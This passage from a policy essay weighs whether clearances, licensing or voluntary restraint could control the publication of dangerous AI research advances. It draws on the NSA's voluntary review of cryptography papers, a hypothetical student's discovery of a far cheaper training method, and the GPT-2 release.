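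The Biden administration kept the memorandum and published detailed guidance in 2022. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, and training in security and export rules. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign recruitment programmes from federally funded projects. Agencies were still phasing in parts of the system in 2025.

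These rules are far less demanding than a clearance. Nobody interviews the researcher's neighbours, and because the disclosures mainly concern senior people on a grant, many doctoral students never file one. A researcher with no foreign ties can comply fully and still publish anything.

*America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, proposes much more extensive vetting, in which AI systems would search for researchers' hidden foreign ties and analyse their voices for signs of risk, and people would review the results. It gives no error rates, so the systems could have the same problem with false alarms as the polygraph.

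### When cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA

The closest precedent for reviewing open AI research comes from cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little domestic competition until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful methods of their own.

In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms-export law. The agency later said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but he advised Martin Hellman to present his students' papers for them. The students were not employees, so the university might have found it harder to justify paying their legal bills, according to a history by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

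The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first tried to get a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival". A group of academics, with the NSA's lawyer as a member, then designed a voluntary system, as described by Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*:

- The NSA invited authors to send it papers when they submitted them to a journal.
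- The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could ignore the result.

George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, voted against it. The government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

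By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. In 1989 it said that it approved about 93% of papers (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). That would mean a higher rate of objections than in the early years, but calculating the number of disputed papers would require the total number reviewed.

Markoff's article was about a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from 1977, who by then worked for Xerox. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, but the NSA said it had no record of a review. A colleague who had received a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who broke no law when he sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network.

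The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. Banks and software companies needed codes, and many more people were working on them. His original fears proved exaggerated because foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected. He now thinks he should have wanted strong codes to reach American companies sooner.

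#### Could it work for AI papers?

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject better than almost anyone.

AI research is much larger. NeurIPS, one of several leading conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. If a government office objected to two papers in every 46, it would have about 870 disputes from that conference alone. Checking all 20,000 would take about 45 experts, each reviewing two papers a day for 220 days a year, and AI companies would be competing to hire the same people.

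Review could be limited to papers that claim a large gain in training efficiency, but authors would have to recognise that their work qualified. The NSA had the same problem when it reviewed the proposal for the grant that funded RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet. It raised no objection because the proposal's wording was too general to reveal the threat.

### A doctoral student finds a better learning algorithm

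Suppose a doctoral student on an NSF grant is studying how small models learn. She holds no clearance and has never worked for an AI company. One of her experiments suggests a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power.

#### When a duty would begin

A grantee who develops a new method has no duty to tell the government about it unless she herself believes it needs classifying. Executive Order 13526 then requires her to protect it and send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide. Even then, the agency probably could not classify the method, because the government neither owns nor controls it.

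A new law could set a clearer starting point, as DOE's "reasonable potential" test does for enrichment research. It might require researchers to report a method that cuts the computation needed for the same result at least tenfold in models of two sizes. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ operations for the smaller model and 10²⁰ for the larger, a researcher could compare the two methods at both sizes in about ten hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

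Many methods that pass such a test would fail in larger models, so the office would receive many false alarms. Requiring a test at 10²³ operations would remove most of them. But the old method would take about a year to run that many operations on her machine, so she would probably need to rent a cluster. By then she might have discussed the idea with other people for months.

#### Who would notice

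If a student had an important idea, her supervisor would probably notice first, then the other students in the group. The university's computing staff can see how many chips she uses but not whether her idea matters. The NSF might learn of it from an annual report. Conference reviewers would understand the paper, but some of them may live abroad, and many authors put their papers online before the reviewers reply.

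Any security review therefore has to happen before she submits the paper. The supervisor is the best person to start it, but a supervisor whose career would benefit from the discovery has a reason to publish. Hellman later admitted that in his dispute with the NSA he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right.

#### What she could withhold

She could publish the general idea and withhold the code, the exact settings and the results for larger models. This would slow other groups down, but if they believed her claim of a tenfold gain, they would know that the rest was worth looking for. She could also say nothing, but then she would lose her thesis and perhaps her first job.

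Withholding the work may also create a legal problem, because the exclusion for fundamental research may no longer apply if she doesn't intend to publish. If the method counts as controlled technology, the university might then need a licence before a Chinese student in the group could keep working on it.

A university could prepare for such a case by naming one person to contact and setting a time limit for a reply. The NSF's terms for a cryptography grant in 1980 gave the government 60 days to review results that might need classification. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated its own. Similar terms for AI could let the student publish if nobody answered in time. If she agreed to wait, the university could record the date of her discovery, let examiners read the thesis in private, and pay her for the delay, as Szilard proposed. It should also promise to pay her legal costs, whether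 or not she counts as an employee.

#### If she leaves or publishes abroad

A researcher who hasn't signed an agreement can take her idea to any employer. The university may own a patent on it, but a patent application normally becomes public after 18 months. An agreement signed during the review could still bind her after she leaves, though a court might not stop her in time.

She could also move to Canada or Germany and publish there. If she is a foreign citizen going home, American officials would have little practical power over her. A co-author abroad could publish without her, and another group might find the method independently, as Joliot's group did with neutrons. A rule that applied only in the United States would mainly delay publication.

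### People with no employer, funder or access

Now suppose she has left university and makes the discovery at home, on the kind of gaming computer Steven Byrnes thinks might be enough. She has no supervisor or grant.

A clearance would give the government no leverage over a researcher who already has the secret, because a clearance is only a condition of access. If she refused one, the worst penalty would be to be denied information she does not need.

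A background investigation that found an independent researcher honest and loyal would not show whether she would publish her work. For such a researcher, the Atomic Energy Act instead treats the information as secret from the moment it is created, which raises free speech problems.

The table compares a clearance with the two main alternatives.

| | Clearance | Licence for the activity | Voluntary restraint |
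|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before someone sees a secret | Before someone does the work | When someone recognises a danger |
| Does it cover a person working alone? | No | Yes, in law | Yes, if she agrees |
| How officials find out | She applies | She applies, or they detect the work | She tells someone |
| If she refuses | She gets no access | Fine or prosecution | Nothing |
| Main weakness | She needs no access | Small experiments look like ordinary computing | One refusal is enough |

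#### Licensing the activity

The United States already licenses some dangerous research without making it secret. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, must register with the government, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access to them. Both requirements apply equally to universities and private companies.

Vetting access to pathogens works because researchers need the pathogen, and officials can count laboratories and shipments. The AI equivalent would be a licence for training runs above a stated amount of computing power. Cloud companies could check for the licence before renting out a large cluster, whether the customer was a company or a well-funded independent researcher.

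A licence for small experiments would be much harder to justify. Officials would have to define a forbidden line of research before anyone had discovered it, then look for it on home computers, even though students all over the country run similar programs every day. Applying would hamper honest people's work, while someone determined to continue could avoid the licence by not mentioning the research. A court might also see a licence to study and discuss mathematics as a restriction on speech.

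Supporters can reply that an imperfect law still deters people and gives the police grounds to act if a friend reports something. That may be true, but the benefit depends on someone making a report, and an office could take reports without the government having to license thousands of harmless projects.

#### Voluntary restraint

A researcher worried about a discovery can already keep it secret without any new law. But everyone else who makes the same discovery has to keep it secret too. If ten groups find a method separately, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The groups may influence each other, so the real figure could be higher or lower. In 1940 the war pushed nearly all the American physicists towards silence at once.

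AI had a small test of this in 2019. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and at first withheld the largest version, fearing misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced it and planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November. The model proved much less dangerous than some had feared, so the graduates' decision did little harm.

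Leahy's change of mind shows that a conversation can work where the government has no authority, provided the researcher knows whom to call. An independent researcher has no department head or security officer. A public office, or a trusted scientific body of the kind Breit set up, could offer her a confidential technical opinion, proof of the date of her discovery and some money if she agrees to delay publication. It should not begin by investigating her background, because someone who expects an interrogation may post the paper instead.
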